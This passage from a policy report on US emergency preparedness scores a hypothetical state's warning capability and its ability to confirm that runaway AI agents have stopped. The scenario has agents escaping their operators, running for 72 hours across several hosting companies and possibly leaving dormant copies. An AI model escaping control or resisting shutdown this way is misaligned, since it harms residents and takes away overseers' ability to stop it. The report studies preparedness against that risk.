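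No core capability covers verifying that an AI agent has been contained. The October federal guidance tells companies to verify containment themselves before letting agents run again. Gruetzemacher leaves both verification and detection out of the framework as beyond its scope. CAISI has the most relevant expertise in the government but no duty to give an opinion. METR showed in the Hugging Face case that outsiders can reconstruct a great deal, but they need the company's permission and its logs. The auditors in the White House accord will check a company's internal controls, not whether a particular agent is still running.

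If CAISI were named as the certifier, its certification would therefore have little evidence behind it. To certify honestly, CAISI would need time to examine the developer's and hosting companies' records, and the power to demand them from a company that expects lawsuits. Congress would have to provide that power. It could also fund research into how to prove that a program is absent, because Somani and colleagues think containment still depends on advances in technical safety work.

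In the meantime, a state can at least decide when its own systems reconnect. It could require the provider to rebuild its computers and issue new passwords first, then reconnect counties in groups, starting with the least important systems and waiting a day between groups. With 29 counties in groups of five, that takes about a week. The state would also have to name the official who approves each group, and that official would rely mainly on what the company that lost control reports.

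## Scoring current capability and gaps in the preparedness review

In its yearly SPR, the hypothetical state scores itself against each target, mostly by subtraction. Deciding what to count is harder, and for AI loss of control that decision can cut a score by two-thirds or keep it at zero for years.

### The five quantities

For most response and recovery targets, the state reports five quantities in the same units as the target. Beginning capability is what it could do at the start of the year, and lost capability is the part that disappeared during the year. What remains is sustained capability. Built capability is whatever the state added, and current capability is what it has now. The sums are simple:

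- sustained = beginning − lost
- current = sustained + built
- gap = target − current

The time limit in the target stays fixed. A December 2025 GAO report on state and local disaster response gives the example of a state that aims to start cleaning up 1,000 hazardous spills within a week. If it could start on 600 in that week, it has 60 percent of the capability it wants, and spills it would reach later don't count.

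FEMA doesn't require all five quantities for every target. Under the *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix*, communities gave figures for lost, sustained and built capability on public warning but not on Cybersecurity, where they gave a current figure and described any changes in words. If the number of facilities with reviewed cyber plans fell from 240 to 180, a reader would have to compare two years' filings or read the written description to find the drop.

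### Warning 1.5 million people

In this example, which uses invented figures, the state bases its warning target on the AI scenario and aims to reach 1,500,000 people within two hours. In a real filing, its earthquake scenario would probably set a larger number.

| Quantity | People reached within two hours | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 600,000 | 430,000 through county alert systems, 100,000 through email and social media, 70,000 through radio and loudspeakers |
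| Lost | 100,000 | Two counties no longer have anyone trained to send alerts |
| Sustained | 500,000 | 600,000 − 100,000 |
| Built | 50,000 | New agreements with local radio stations |
| Current | 550,000 | 500,000 + 50,000 |
| Gap | 950,000 | 1,500,000 − 550,000 |

The state can reach about 37 percent of the people it wants to reach, and the gap comes from ordinary staffing shortages. Small counties may have only one or two emergency management employees, according to GAO, so one resignation can end a county's ability to send alerts at night. State offices are short-staffed too. *Key Insights* (2026), from NEMA, the association of state emergency management directors, reports 1,245 vacancies among 8,613 state emergency management and homeland security positions, or about one in seven.

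A score of 37 percent would be low for a real state. GAO reviewed the 2024 self-assessments of ten states that had recently had major disasters. Their scores on public warning ranged from 25 to 100 percent, with a median of 88. GAO cautions that the states scored themselves against their own targets, and that the ten don't represent the whole country.

The state has to repeat the calculation for residents with access and functional needs and for those with limited English. These scores can be much lower than the overall score. The lowest in GAO's sample were 10 percent for people with access and functional needs and 20 percent for people with limited English.

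### The same channels during the AI incident

The 550,000 assumes that every channel works. In the scenario, an IT provider disconnects its clients, including 29 counties, and half a million customers lose communications. If all the county alert systems behind the figure run on the provider's computers, and half the people who rely on email and social media are offline, the state's capability looks like this:

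| Channel | Ordinary day | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| County alert systems | 330,000 | 0 |
| Email and social media | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Radio and loudspeakers | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Current capability | 550,000 | 170,000 |
| Gap | 950,000 | 1,330,000 |

The score drops from 37 percent to 11 percent. The new score is probably a little too low, because the state counted each person under only one channel, and some of the 330,000 people who normally get county alerts also own a radio.

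Entering the lower figure takes some care. If the state keeps its beginning capability at 600,000 and its built capability at 50,000, it must report a loss of 480,000 to reach 170,000. Readers would wonder what had gone so wrong during the year, when the state had only looked more closely at its dependence on one company.

Recalculating the beginning figure on the same basis would be more accurate. At the start of the year, the channels that would have survived could reach 120,000 people, made up of 50,000 through email and social media and 70,000 through radio and loudspeakers. The state lost none of that capability and built 50,000, which gives 170,000. The 100,000 loss no longer counts because those two counties' alerts went through the provider and would have failed anyway. The state should explain the recalculation, since its beginning capability will no longer match the current capability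 it reported the year before.

If the earthquake sets the warning target, the state has to score itself against the earthquake and can report its figure for the AI incident only in a free-text field. The standard target has no blank for how many channels share a supplier, although FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* warns that organizations relying on outside IT companies are vulnerable when those companies have downtime.

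The state could cheaply add most of the 330,000 back to its capability count by signing and testing agreements to send alerts for the counties, as long as people's phones were still working.

### Confirmation from three companies

No standard target covers finding out whether a runaway AI system has stopped, one of the tasks that no agency has both the duty and the power to perform. The state can write an optional target and file it under Operational Coordination:

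> Within 4 hours of notice of an AI loss of control, obtain confirmation from 3 outside companies that the system has stopped.

The three companies would be the software company whose agents escaped, the developer of the model the agents use, and the cloud company that normally hosts them. The state has no contract with any of them, has no number to call at night, and has never tried to reach them. Its beginning, lost, sustained, built and current capabilities are all 0, and the gap is 3. In a real incident, the software company might well call the governor first, but the state can't plan on that.

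The state needs a rule for when to raise the count from 0 to 1. It could reasonably count a company once the company has agreed in writing to respond and has had someone who can see the agents' records answer a nighttime test call within four hours. Collecting three phone numbers would not be enough. The written agreement could come through the IT provider, which already has a contract with the software company.

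The target's wording is flawed because the agents in the scenario keep running for 72 hours. At 10:40 a.m. on Tuesday, four hours after the stop order, three honest companies would all answer "not yet", and the state would miss its target although everyone had done what it asked. An official who wanted to report 3 out of 3 would also have a reason to accept a hasty yes. A better target would ask each company for a written statement of whether the system has stopped and how the company knows.

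Even three well-founded yeses wouldn't prove that the incident was over, because the target covers only the companies the state knew about beforehand.

### Confidence, priority and reasons for the gap

The state also rates its confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5 (highest). A 3 would suit the 550,000 estimate, because the state knows how many people have signed up for alerts and has tested most of the channels, but never all of them in one night. The 170,000 estimate should get a 2, because the list of client counties is reliable but the assumption that half the email audience would be offline is a guess.

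For the three companies, confidence should be 5 because officials can be nearly certain that the state has no agreements. If they later sign three contracts but make no test calls, they might be tempted to report a current capability of 3. Their confidence in that figure should fall to 2 at most, even though signing the contracts is real progress.

The state should explain its confidence ratings in the text because readers may not interpret them as the assessor intended. In the national report, FEMA treats low confidence ratings as a sign that communities doubt they can raise their scores, but an assessor might give a 2 because the data were poor.

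The priority rating shows how important the state thinks it is to build or sustain a capability compared with the others. The State of Oregon uses high, medium and low. Most states would rate public warning high. The three-company target should probably be high as well, since contracts and test calls cost little, and without a high rating a gap of 3 looks trivial beside a gap of 950,000. If the state rates priority by core capability, as Oregon does on its survey, the target will get the same rating as Operational Coordination.

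The state then explains each gap under the five POETE headings:

| Area | Public warning | Confirmation from three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No agreement for the state to send alerts on behalf of client counties | No list of the AI products that state suppliers use, and no agreed meaning of "stopped" |
| Organization | Two counties have nobody assigned to send alerts | No official has the job of calling, and no contract obliges the companies to answer |
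| Equipment | Counties send alerts from the provider's computers | N/A |
| Training | Backup staff haven't learned the alert software | Duty officers don't know what evidence to ask for |
| Exercises | No test with the provider disconnected | Nobody has tried calling the companies at night |

Real entries can be much shorter. The Central Texas Council of Governments (CTCOG, 2025) lists "Create/research Cybersecurity Plan" among the planning gaps in its regional SPR. An outsider can't tell whether the region has no plan, an old one or a draft. Staff will know what they meant when the capability is familiar, but an entry on AI loss of control may have to make sense three years later to someone who wasn't involved in writing it.

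The five headings work well for public warning, where the state can close every gap with its own staff and money. They suit the three companies less well, because the main obstacle is that the companies have no duty to answer. The closest heading is Organization, which normally covers things like staffing and teams, so a reader who sees a gap there may assume that the state should hire somebody. Hiring somebody to make the calls would help, but the companies could still decline to answer.

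### Reporting the money

According to GAO, states mark each of several FEMA preparedness grants as a primary source, an additional source or not a source in the SPR's funding step. Oregon defines a primary source as one that pays 50 percent or more.

Suppose the invented state's warning work costs $400,000 a year, with $240,000 from the Emergency Management Performance Grant and $160,000 from the state budget. The grant is the primary source because it pays 60 percent, and the state budget is an additional source. The categories are crude because under Oregon's definitions a grant that paid 49 percent would get the same mark as one that paid 2 percent.

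The entry is still useful because so much of the capability depends on staff paid through grants. The six of the ten states that answered GAO's staffing questions used FEMA grants to pay for 42 to 74 percent of their emergency management workforce. If Congress cut those grants, the effect would appear a year later as lost capability in public warning and many other areas.

For the three companies, the state marks every grant as not a source because there is no capability to fund. If the state later used a grant to pay the person who negotiates the contracts, that grant could be the primary source for a capability that cost a few weeks' salary.

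### Only capability inside the community counts

In the SPR, the state counts only what it could do itself, without federal help or mutual aid from other states. FEMA's 2019 guidance sets the limit at the community's geographic boundary, so the state counts an electric company within its borders but not a line crew from a neighboring state.

If two neighboring states both counted the same rescue team, each would look well prepared, but the team might not be able to help both if an earthquake hit them at once. The gap between a state's target and its current capability gives a rough idea of how much help it would have to request. A state that wants to shelter 9,000 people and can shelter 6,000 will need outside help for the other 3,000.

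The rule suits mutual aid in the AI scenario particularly well, because the two neighboring states use the same provider and need the same specialists, so they would have few technicians to lend. FEMA regional officials made a similar point about disasters in general, telling GAO that states could struggle to manage events that affect several states or the whole country at once.

The rule works badly for stopping the agents. After an ice storm, most of the people who can end the emergency are line crews and road workers inside the state, and outsiders add to their numbers. In a loss of control, the people who can end it may all work for companies elsewhere. Two states could therefore have identical SPRs even if one state's suppliers use agents from a company that can halt them within a minute and the other's use agents from a company that has never tested a shutdown. Residents of the second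 state could face a far longer blackout.

The boundary can also make a state look better prepared than it is. Read literally, FEMA's guidance would let a state with a large AI developer count the developer's engineers as capability inside its borders, although the state may have no power to direct them. A neighboring state that depended on the same engineers would count none of them.

It makes more sense to score capability by who performs the task than to exclude all federal help. State and county staff write and send phone alerts, so the state should count them even though they travel through FEMA's system. Excluding them could remove most of the state's public warning capability. Likewise, state staff would call the three companies, and the state can count a tested agreement to get an answer, but not a company's ability to stop the agents.

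A state can describe in the text what AI companies could do. Oregon does this for mutual aid by asking separately whether agreements would help and how. The invented state could list what each company has promised and what would happen if it didn't answer. FEMA can't add up these descriptions across states, but the governor's staff could read them during an incident.

### Full scores for reviewing plans

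FEMA asked RAND to evaluate the THIRA and the risk assessment that communities do for mitigation plans. For *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management*, Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues (2024) examined a sample of filings and heard from 259 people in 78 interviews and listening sessions. FEMA staff told them that many jurisdictions supply solid data, but that a significant proportion guess or even manipulate theirs. This is the impression of staff who receive the filings, and the report's summary doesn't give the number of jurisdictions it covers.

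A state can get a misleading score without manipulating anything, as the invented state's 240 out of 240 on Cybersecurity shows. Under FEMA's guidance, the state doesn't have to review the plans, because the target measures only whether each facility's own trusted reviewer has done so. Risk and Disaster Resilience Assessment has a similar target, which counts the hazard scenarios a community models within a set period. A state that planned to model five storms and floods and did so would score 100 percent.

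In the 2023 national data, the latest FEMA appears to have published in a National Preparedness Report, the highest-scoring capabilities included Situational Assessment, Risk and Disaster Resilience Assessment, and Operational Communications. The three lowest were Housing, Natural and Cultural Resources, and Mass Care Services. Communities reached only 59 percent of their Mass Care targets on average.

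An AI incident would strain Situational Assessment far more than Housing, but the Situational Assessment target measures only whether reports go out on time. In GAO's sample, the states that used that target scored between 90 and 100 percent. They may well be able to send reports that reliably, but during a loss of control those reports could contain very little information.

### Targets set too low

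A state that can warn 550,000 people in two hours could lower its target from 1,500,000 to 550,000 and score 100 percent without warning anyone new. It could also raise its score less conspicuously by extending the time limit. If this hypothetical state could reach 1,200,000 people in six hours, changing the limit from two hours to six would raise its score from 37 percent to 80. Six hours might suit an earthquake, when most people already know that something has happened, but it is a long time in a blackout near 10°F, when people are tempted to run generators indoors.

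An official who wants to avoid criticism has a reason to understate a capability gap. But reported gaps help to justify grants, so an official who is writing a grant application has a reason to overstate the gap in something the state wants to buy. Many state and local officials told Barnosky and colleagues that they used the THIRA only to secure grants.

The ten states in GAO's study reported meeting between 12 and 90 percent of their response targets, and five met less than 20 percent. Some of that spread must reflect real differences in resources, and some comes from the measure, which counts a state at 95 percent of a target as having missed it. Without comparing the targets, nobody can tell how much of the rest comes from some states setting more ambitious ones. GAO didn't identify the states.

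Common standards would make this easier to judge. NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), a summary from an association of special districts, says the council reviewing FEMA recommended encouraging states to adopt national capability standards. A standard for warning people could stop a state from setting its target at what it can already do. The three-company target would need its own standard.

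### Gaps that nobody records

The SPR includes the gap of 3 only because the state chose to write an optional target. Without that target, the SPR would contain no number for the state's inability to confirm that the agents had stopped, and no one would have to explain it. This is probably the most common way for gaps in AI preparedness to go unreported, because it doesn't require dishonesty or a mistake.

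The people who could point out the omission are often absent from the THIRA process. More than half of the states and urban areas that Barnosky and colleagues studied did not include participants from community groups, critical utilities, the federal government, nonprofits or private companies. Experienced emergency managers can make up for some of that when the threat is a flood, but the utility engineers and the IT provider have most of the facts about the AI incident.

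Gaps that local officials notice may not reach the state. Barnosky and colleagues found little evidence that the gaps states reported matched those of their urban areas, and state officials often described distortions when they combined local information. If the invented state's largest city, where the IT provider is based, recorded that it couldn't reach the software company at night, the state's SPR might still omit this gap.

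Short grant deadlines make it harder to look for gaps that nobody has scored. HSToday's *Modernized Stakeholder Preparedness Review Streamlines Reporting for Communities* describes a dashboard that picks out a community's lowest-scoring capabilities so that officials can choose projects within minutes. In 2025, according to HSToday, jurisdictions had days instead of several months to prepare applications for the main homeland security grants. The dashboard is a sensible response to a short deadline, but it can find only gaps that have been scored. If the invented state hadn't entered its 0 out of 3, the dashboard would show a strong Operational Coordination score instead of putting that gap at the top of the list.

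FEMA bases its national list of the most stressful hazards on what communities report, so a hazard they omit tends to stay off the list. In 2023 the top two were earthquakes and hurricanes, the first time since 2019 that cyberattacks were not among them. A state that treats AI loss of control as a kind of cyberattack may therefore be attaching it to a hazard that is used to set fewer targets than before. FEMA's 2024 report discusses AI mainly as a tool that helps adversaries attack and forecasters predict the weather, rather than as a system that could act against its own operators.

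Barnosky and colleagues conclude that FEMA didn't design either assessment to anticipate events that differ from the historical record. They suggest risk assessment methods for communities, including some suited to novel and unpredictable events. FEMA's *HIRA/THIRA Listening Session* (2024), slides for a meeting with state officials that October, lists shared timelines and a single data system under "proposed actions" and tools for emerging risks under "possible actions". Sixteen months later, FEMA proposed to extend the existing forms without change.

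Until FEMA offers something better, the hypothetical state can use the SPR's functional area entries, which don't require a target. Oregon's list for Operational Coordination includes establishing lines of communication and establishing roles and responsibilities. The state could record there that it has no way to reach the companies that run AI agents on its suppliers' networks. The entry wouldn't have a number, but a grant writer or an auditor could find it.

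## Entering the hazard at state or national level

The invented state can report its gap of 3 but can't close it alone. An official there might reasonably ask whether AI loss of control belongs in a state THIRA, or whether the federal government should assess it once for everyone.

### What each level can do

The main reason to enter the hazard at state level is that the harm is local. When 400,000 customers lose power in temperatures near 10°F, they need help from people who know which nursing homes have generators. Federal officials are also unlikely to know that 29 counties share one IT provider. A state can write the entry without anyone's permission. And because grants go to reported gaps, a gap recorded in the state's SPR is more useful to its grant writer than one recorded in a federal document.

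The main reason for a federal entry is that most of the means of stopping the agents are outside the affected state or territory. If each of the 56 states and territories asked the same three AI companies for a promise to answer, they would have to negotiate 168 agreements. A federal agency could negotiate three and pass the answers on.

A national assessment would also have a more useful boundary. In the scenario, the last agents run on servers at six hosting companies, four of them American. The invented state can't count a company outside its borders as its own capability. A national assessment could count the four American companies if they had agreed to act and shown in a drill that they could, which would leave the two companies abroad as the gap.

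The hazard therefore needs separate state and federal entries. The state's entry would cover the blackout, the warnings and the utilities' ability to work without their supplier. The federal entry would cover finding the agents, stopping them and confirming that they had stopped. The state's entry is worth having even if federal officials never write theirs. The federal entry would be less useful alone, because even if a federal agency stopped the agents within a day, 29 counties would still never have planned to work without their provider.

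The state's largest city, where the provider is based, could also list the hazard if it receives an urban area grant. Its officials could most easily talk to the provider's staff, but they would count only harm inside the urban area, and most of the 29 counties are probably outside it. The state is the smallest jurisdiction that contains the whole blackout.

### The national THIRA

FEMA completed a national THIRA in 2019, partly to meet the Disaster Recovery Reform Act of 2018, according to *Overview and Methodology for Completing 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification* (2019), a notice from WaterISAC, the water utilities' information-sharing center. Congress wanted a national assessment of capability gaps to help set grant priorities. FEMA cut an initial list of 59 threats and hazards to nine scenarios, then wrote the impacts and targets in the phrases that communities use. GAO's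 *National Preparedness* (2020) describes how FEMA combines the national and community assessments to find the country's capability gaps. The grant system had paid out more than $52 billion since 2002.

FEMA chooses the national scenarios, so a state can argue for one but can't add it to the list. The invented incident would almost certainly be too small for a list of nine. Even if ten states of the same size used the same provider and suffered equally, 4 million customers would lose power and 15 million people would be affected, while a pandemic can reach the whole population. Federal planners could write a bigger AI scenario, but the July attack on Hugging Face is even weaker evidence for ten states losing power at once than for one state losing power.

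Loss of control is better described by how long it would take to stop, but FEMA's standard phrases have no blank for that at the state or national level.

The Strategic National Risk Assessment, the study behind the Goal, was more open to new hazards. When FEMA (2015) prepared an update, it asked participants to submit summary sheets on particular threats and hazards, with supporting information, and to supply data for any correction to the 2011 findings. If FEMA repeated the exercise, CISA or CAISI could sponsor AI loss of control, but they would have trouble providing the necessary data until AI companies log their incidents consistently.

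### The National Risk Register

In *Executive Order 14239* (White House, 2025), signed on March 18, 2025, President Trump directed the national security adviser to work with the budget director to coordinate a National Risk Register within 240 days, by mid-November 2025. The register is supposed to quantify risks to infrastructure and its users. Those figures would inform federal budgets, intelligence work, and state and private investment, so an entry could eventually matter more to a state than a line in the national THIRA.

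The register was still missing in June 2026. The same order had set a 90-day deadline for a resilience strategy, but the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out about a year late and listed the register as something still to implement. The White House does not appear to have published the register since, so outsiders can't check whether AI is on it.

The order covers "natural and malign risks", and a runaway agent that no one meant to do harm fits neither category. An official could stretch "malign" to include it, or treat it as a weakness that a malign actor might exploit, which would classify it as a cyberattack again. The hazard also needs a probability, and the estimate of about 1 percent for a single state in a three-year cycle depends on a pure guess.

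The strategy also makes the hazard harder to propose. It calls for realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", and mentions AI only as a technology to build and adopt. Reviewers would probably dismiss a submission that opened with human extinction as speculative. Opening with AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, or with a government that learned of a breach three months late, would give the submission a better chance.

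The strategy also contains the best argument for a federal entry. The White House wants to reserve federal effort for "events no state can manage alone" and for those that companies can't coordinate by themselves. An AI system that runs on servers in several states and two foreign countries, and that its operator can't stop, fits that description better than most hurricanes do. The order requires a review of the register only every four years, or as appropriate, so a hazard left out of the first edition might not be added until 2030 or later.

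### The global catastrophic risk law

Congress has already made FEMA consider AI once, through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act told the Secretary of Homeland Security and FEMA's administrator to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), the resulting assessment, covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

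That assessment is a useful precedent because it shows that a federal risk assessment can include AI alongside pandemics without anyone first agreeing on how likely the AI risk is. But the law concerns events that could significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. A three-day blackout in one state is far less severe, so the assessment can't serve as a model for a state scenario.

The Act also called for an annex to federal operational plans on how to meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. There is little public sign that the work reached the THIRA, but discussion has continued outside FEMA. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where experts and two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, discussed "no-regrets" actions on AI risks, including loss of control. No-regrets actions are worth taking even if the feared event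 never happens. One example is practicing a day without the IT provider, which could also fail because of a fire.

### FEMA's capacity in 2026

Most changes to the framework would need FEMA staff to write, consult and train, and the agency now has fewer staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO found that recent staff reductions had worsened FEMA's long-standing workforce problems. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026) reports that FEMA confirmed it had closed its Individual and Community Preparedness Division in September 2025.

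FEMA has also lost an advisory body that had advised it on AI. The FEMA National Advisory Council's *Annual Report* (2024) included a recommendation on AI, cybersecurity and disinformation. About two months later, President Trump dismissed all the council's members.

The president then set up another body, the FEMA Review Council, to examine the whole agency. In July 2025 the council surveyed state, local and tribal agencies on each of the 32 core capabilities. According to the Association of Washington Cities' *FEMA Review Council releases long-anticipated final report* (2026), cities had to consider how FEMA supported them and whether they could take over if that support ended. None of the 32 capabilities covers stopping an AI system, so the survey had no section for asking who should do it. FEMA can hand sheltering over to the states because both know how to do it, but it can't hand over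 the job of stopping an AI system because nobody has that job.

The Review Council approved its final report on May 7, 2026. It wants states to manage disasters and local governments to carry out the response, with federal support. Drafts had included a 50 percent staff cut, according to news reports. In the final version, the council recommends a review of staffing and still expects a smaller workforce. The recommendations are advisory, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Council Backs Overhaul of Disaster Response* (2026) reports that at least half of them need action by Congress.

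#### States on their own

The Review Council would reserve federal aid for "truly significant events" and require states to spend a minimum amount each year before requesting a disaster declaration, according to Smart Cities Dive. It would also cut the federal share of costs from 75–100 percent to 50–75 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*. If the invented incident produced $40 million in eligible costs, the state's maximum share would rise from $10 million to $20 million.

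An AI incident might not qualify for the fullest federal aid even under the present rules. The Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A blackout caused by software agents is none of these. The president could instead declare an emergency, which the Act defines loosely but which brings narrower aid. Presidents have stretched the definition of a major disaster before, notably for COVID-19, so a governor should ask for a major disaster declaration, but state planners should not assume the president will grant it.

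This strengthens the case for a state entry but also shows its limit. Kevin Guthrie, Florida's emergency management director and a member of the Review Council, told states to "figure it out" on long-term housing, CBS News reported. States can probably do that for housing, since they have builders, land and housing agencies, but they can't do it for a server in another country.

The Review Council wants the change to take two to three years, so it would fall during the 2028 THIRA. The Federation of American Scientists considers that timeline unrealistic because many states lack the money and staff, and some legislatures, such as Texas's, meet only every two years. State emergency offices that are taking on new duties in 2028 will not seek out another hazard to study, so it would help to have a draft entry on AI loss of control ready before then.

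#### National standards

The Review Council's advice on standards offers the most promising opening. The Council recommended national capability standards for states to adopt, along with standards for catastrophic planning and exercises. NSDA adds that a governing board of federal, state, local, tribal and territorial members would codify national minimums. A state could ask that board for a standard on working for 72 hours without a major technology supplier, and the exercise standards could require a matching drill.

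The board might not be able to cover Cybersecurity, however, because the minimums would address incident response and recovery, and FEMA lists Cybersecurity only under Protection. A proposal under Operational Coordination would avoid the problem because that capability belongs to all five mission areas.

Berginnis, whose group works on hazard mitigation, told ENR that the report seems to impose many requirements while offering little help to meet them. That objection is stronger for AI than for floods, since a small county can at least hire a floodplain consultant. The Review Council did suggest a possible one-time increase in the Emergency Management Performance Grant, the FEMA grant best suited to AI loss of control.

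*Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026), a summary by the consultancy KPMG, lists expanding "federal cyber and AI operations" among the Council's recommendations. The recommendation appears beside upgrades to alert systems and search teams, so it more likely refers to using AI than to responding to a loss of control. It therefore gives states little reason to expect FEMA to take on the hazard.

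### Four ways to change the framework

The times in the table are estimates, based on how long similar federal work usually takes.

| Change | Who decides | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret existing capabilities | The community for itself, or FEMA for everyone | Weeks for a community, months for FEMA guidance |
| Add optional targets | The community, or FEMA and the White House budget office if the target becomes standard | By the end of 2028 for a community, most of a year for a standard target |
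| Write an incident annex | The state for its own emergency plan, or FEMA and other departments for a federal plan | Several months for a state, a year or more for a federal annex |
| Add a core capability | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the president | Several years |

#### Reinterpreting what is there

A community can decide today that the Operational Coordination capability includes being able to reach an AI company at night. This costs nothing and keeps the hazard inside a system that staff already understand. But the 56 states and territories could each interpret the capabilities differently. FEMA could prevent much of this inconsistency with a few pages of guidance and one model scenario, such as a blackout, which would also save each state from writing its own.

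Guidance can't remove the terrorism limit on the Prevention mission area, because Presidential Policy Directive 8, the 2011 order behind the National Preparedness Goal, sets that limit. The president could change the directive, which Executive Order 14239 put on a list of policies to review and possibly replace. The review is meant to move away from an all-hazards approach, so a replacement might lift the terrorism limit or discard the 32 capabilities.

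#### Optional targets

Unlike reinterpretation, optional targets attach a number to the hazard. A state could include both the two-hour disconnection target and the three-company target in its 2028 THIRA without anyone's approval. The targets are also easy to drop. If a new director finds the gap of 3 embarrassing, the state can leave the target out of its next THIRA.

FEMA could prevent that by adopting one as a standard target, but a new field on a federal form generally needs public notice, 60 days for comments, 30 more days for comments to the budget office, and that office's approval. States start checking the year's requirements in the spring, so FEMA would have to publish its proposal by about the middle of 2027 to include the target in the 2028 THIRA. Waiting until the forms next come up for renewal would probably delay the change until around 2029, after most communities have set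 their targets through 2031.

#### An incident annex

An annex supplements an emergency plan by setting out who does what in one kind of incident. The federal government has annexes for biological incidents, nuclear and radiological incidents, and long power outages. An annex suits AI loss of control because the difficulty is mostly in assigning responsibilities, and an annex does not change the 32 core capabilities. Agencies can also test it in an exercise and correct it afterward.

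The strongest objection is that an annex can assign duties but can't create powers. If no official can make a hosting company switch off a server, the annex can only name the person who will ask. That would still be an improvement, since the invented state doesn't know whom to call in Washington. Federal annexes also refer to Emergency Support Functions, which group federal agencies by task. Executive Order 14239 directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to propose changes to those functions, so FEMA would be basing the annex on groupings that may change.

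A state can avoid most of this by writing its own annex. The governor's office, the state's security staff, the utilities and the main IT suppliers would need to meet for a few days, and drafting would take some months. For a state that can take on only one project beyond its THIRA entry, this looks like the best choice, because responders would consult the annex during an incident.

#### A 33rd core capability

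The first edition of the Goal, in 2011, had 31 capabilities, and the 2015 edition added Fire Management and Suppression. That change took four years, and firefighting already had a profession, equipment and budgets across the country. A capability for controlling runaway AI would start with almost none of these.

Supporters could reply that this is why a core capability is needed. It would bring standard targets, an SPR score and a place in the National Preparedness Report, and states would have to record the gap. The added paperwork would be modest, at about 11 hours a year per respondent, based on FEMA's estimate for both assessments and assuming the work divides evenly across capabilities.

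The more serious worry is that the list is meant for capabilities that serve many hazards. It has no Earthquake capability. It includes shelters, warnings and rescue teams because money spent on them is useful whichever hazard occurs. A capability that serves a single hazard could go unused for decades while communities reach only 59 percent of their Mass Care targets. Advocates for other neglected hazards would then want their own capabilities, and if each were added, the list would soon no longer be one of common tasks. CNA (2026), a research organization, notes that the all-hazards Goal has no distinct planning scenarios for a military attack by another country, a threat with a longer history than AI loss of control.

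The core capabilities list is not entirely all-hazards, since Forensics and Attribution applies only to terrorism. The White House has declared that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and wants to replace it with rankings based on measured risk. AI loss of control has no reliable rate of occurrence, so it would do worse under those rankings than it does now. People who want it on the list therefore have more reason to defend the all-hazards system than to attack it.

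It is also too early to say what the capability would consist of. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts because it was uncertain which legal and policy measures would reduce such risks. Firefighters could tell FEMA in 2015 what a fire engine and a trained crew could do, but nobody can yet say what a team searching for dormant copies of an AI system could do.

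If FEMA does add a capability, it should name the task rather than the hazard. "Find and shut off a technological cause that is still doing harm" would cover a runaway agent, a faulty update that keeps spreading, and control software that keeps opening the wrong valve. The capability would overlap with Cybersecurity, and plant operators are already responsible for some of this work. But it would give communities a reason to practice with suppliers they depend on every day, and FEMA could try the wording as an optional target in a few volunteer states before asking the president to change the National Preparedness Goal.
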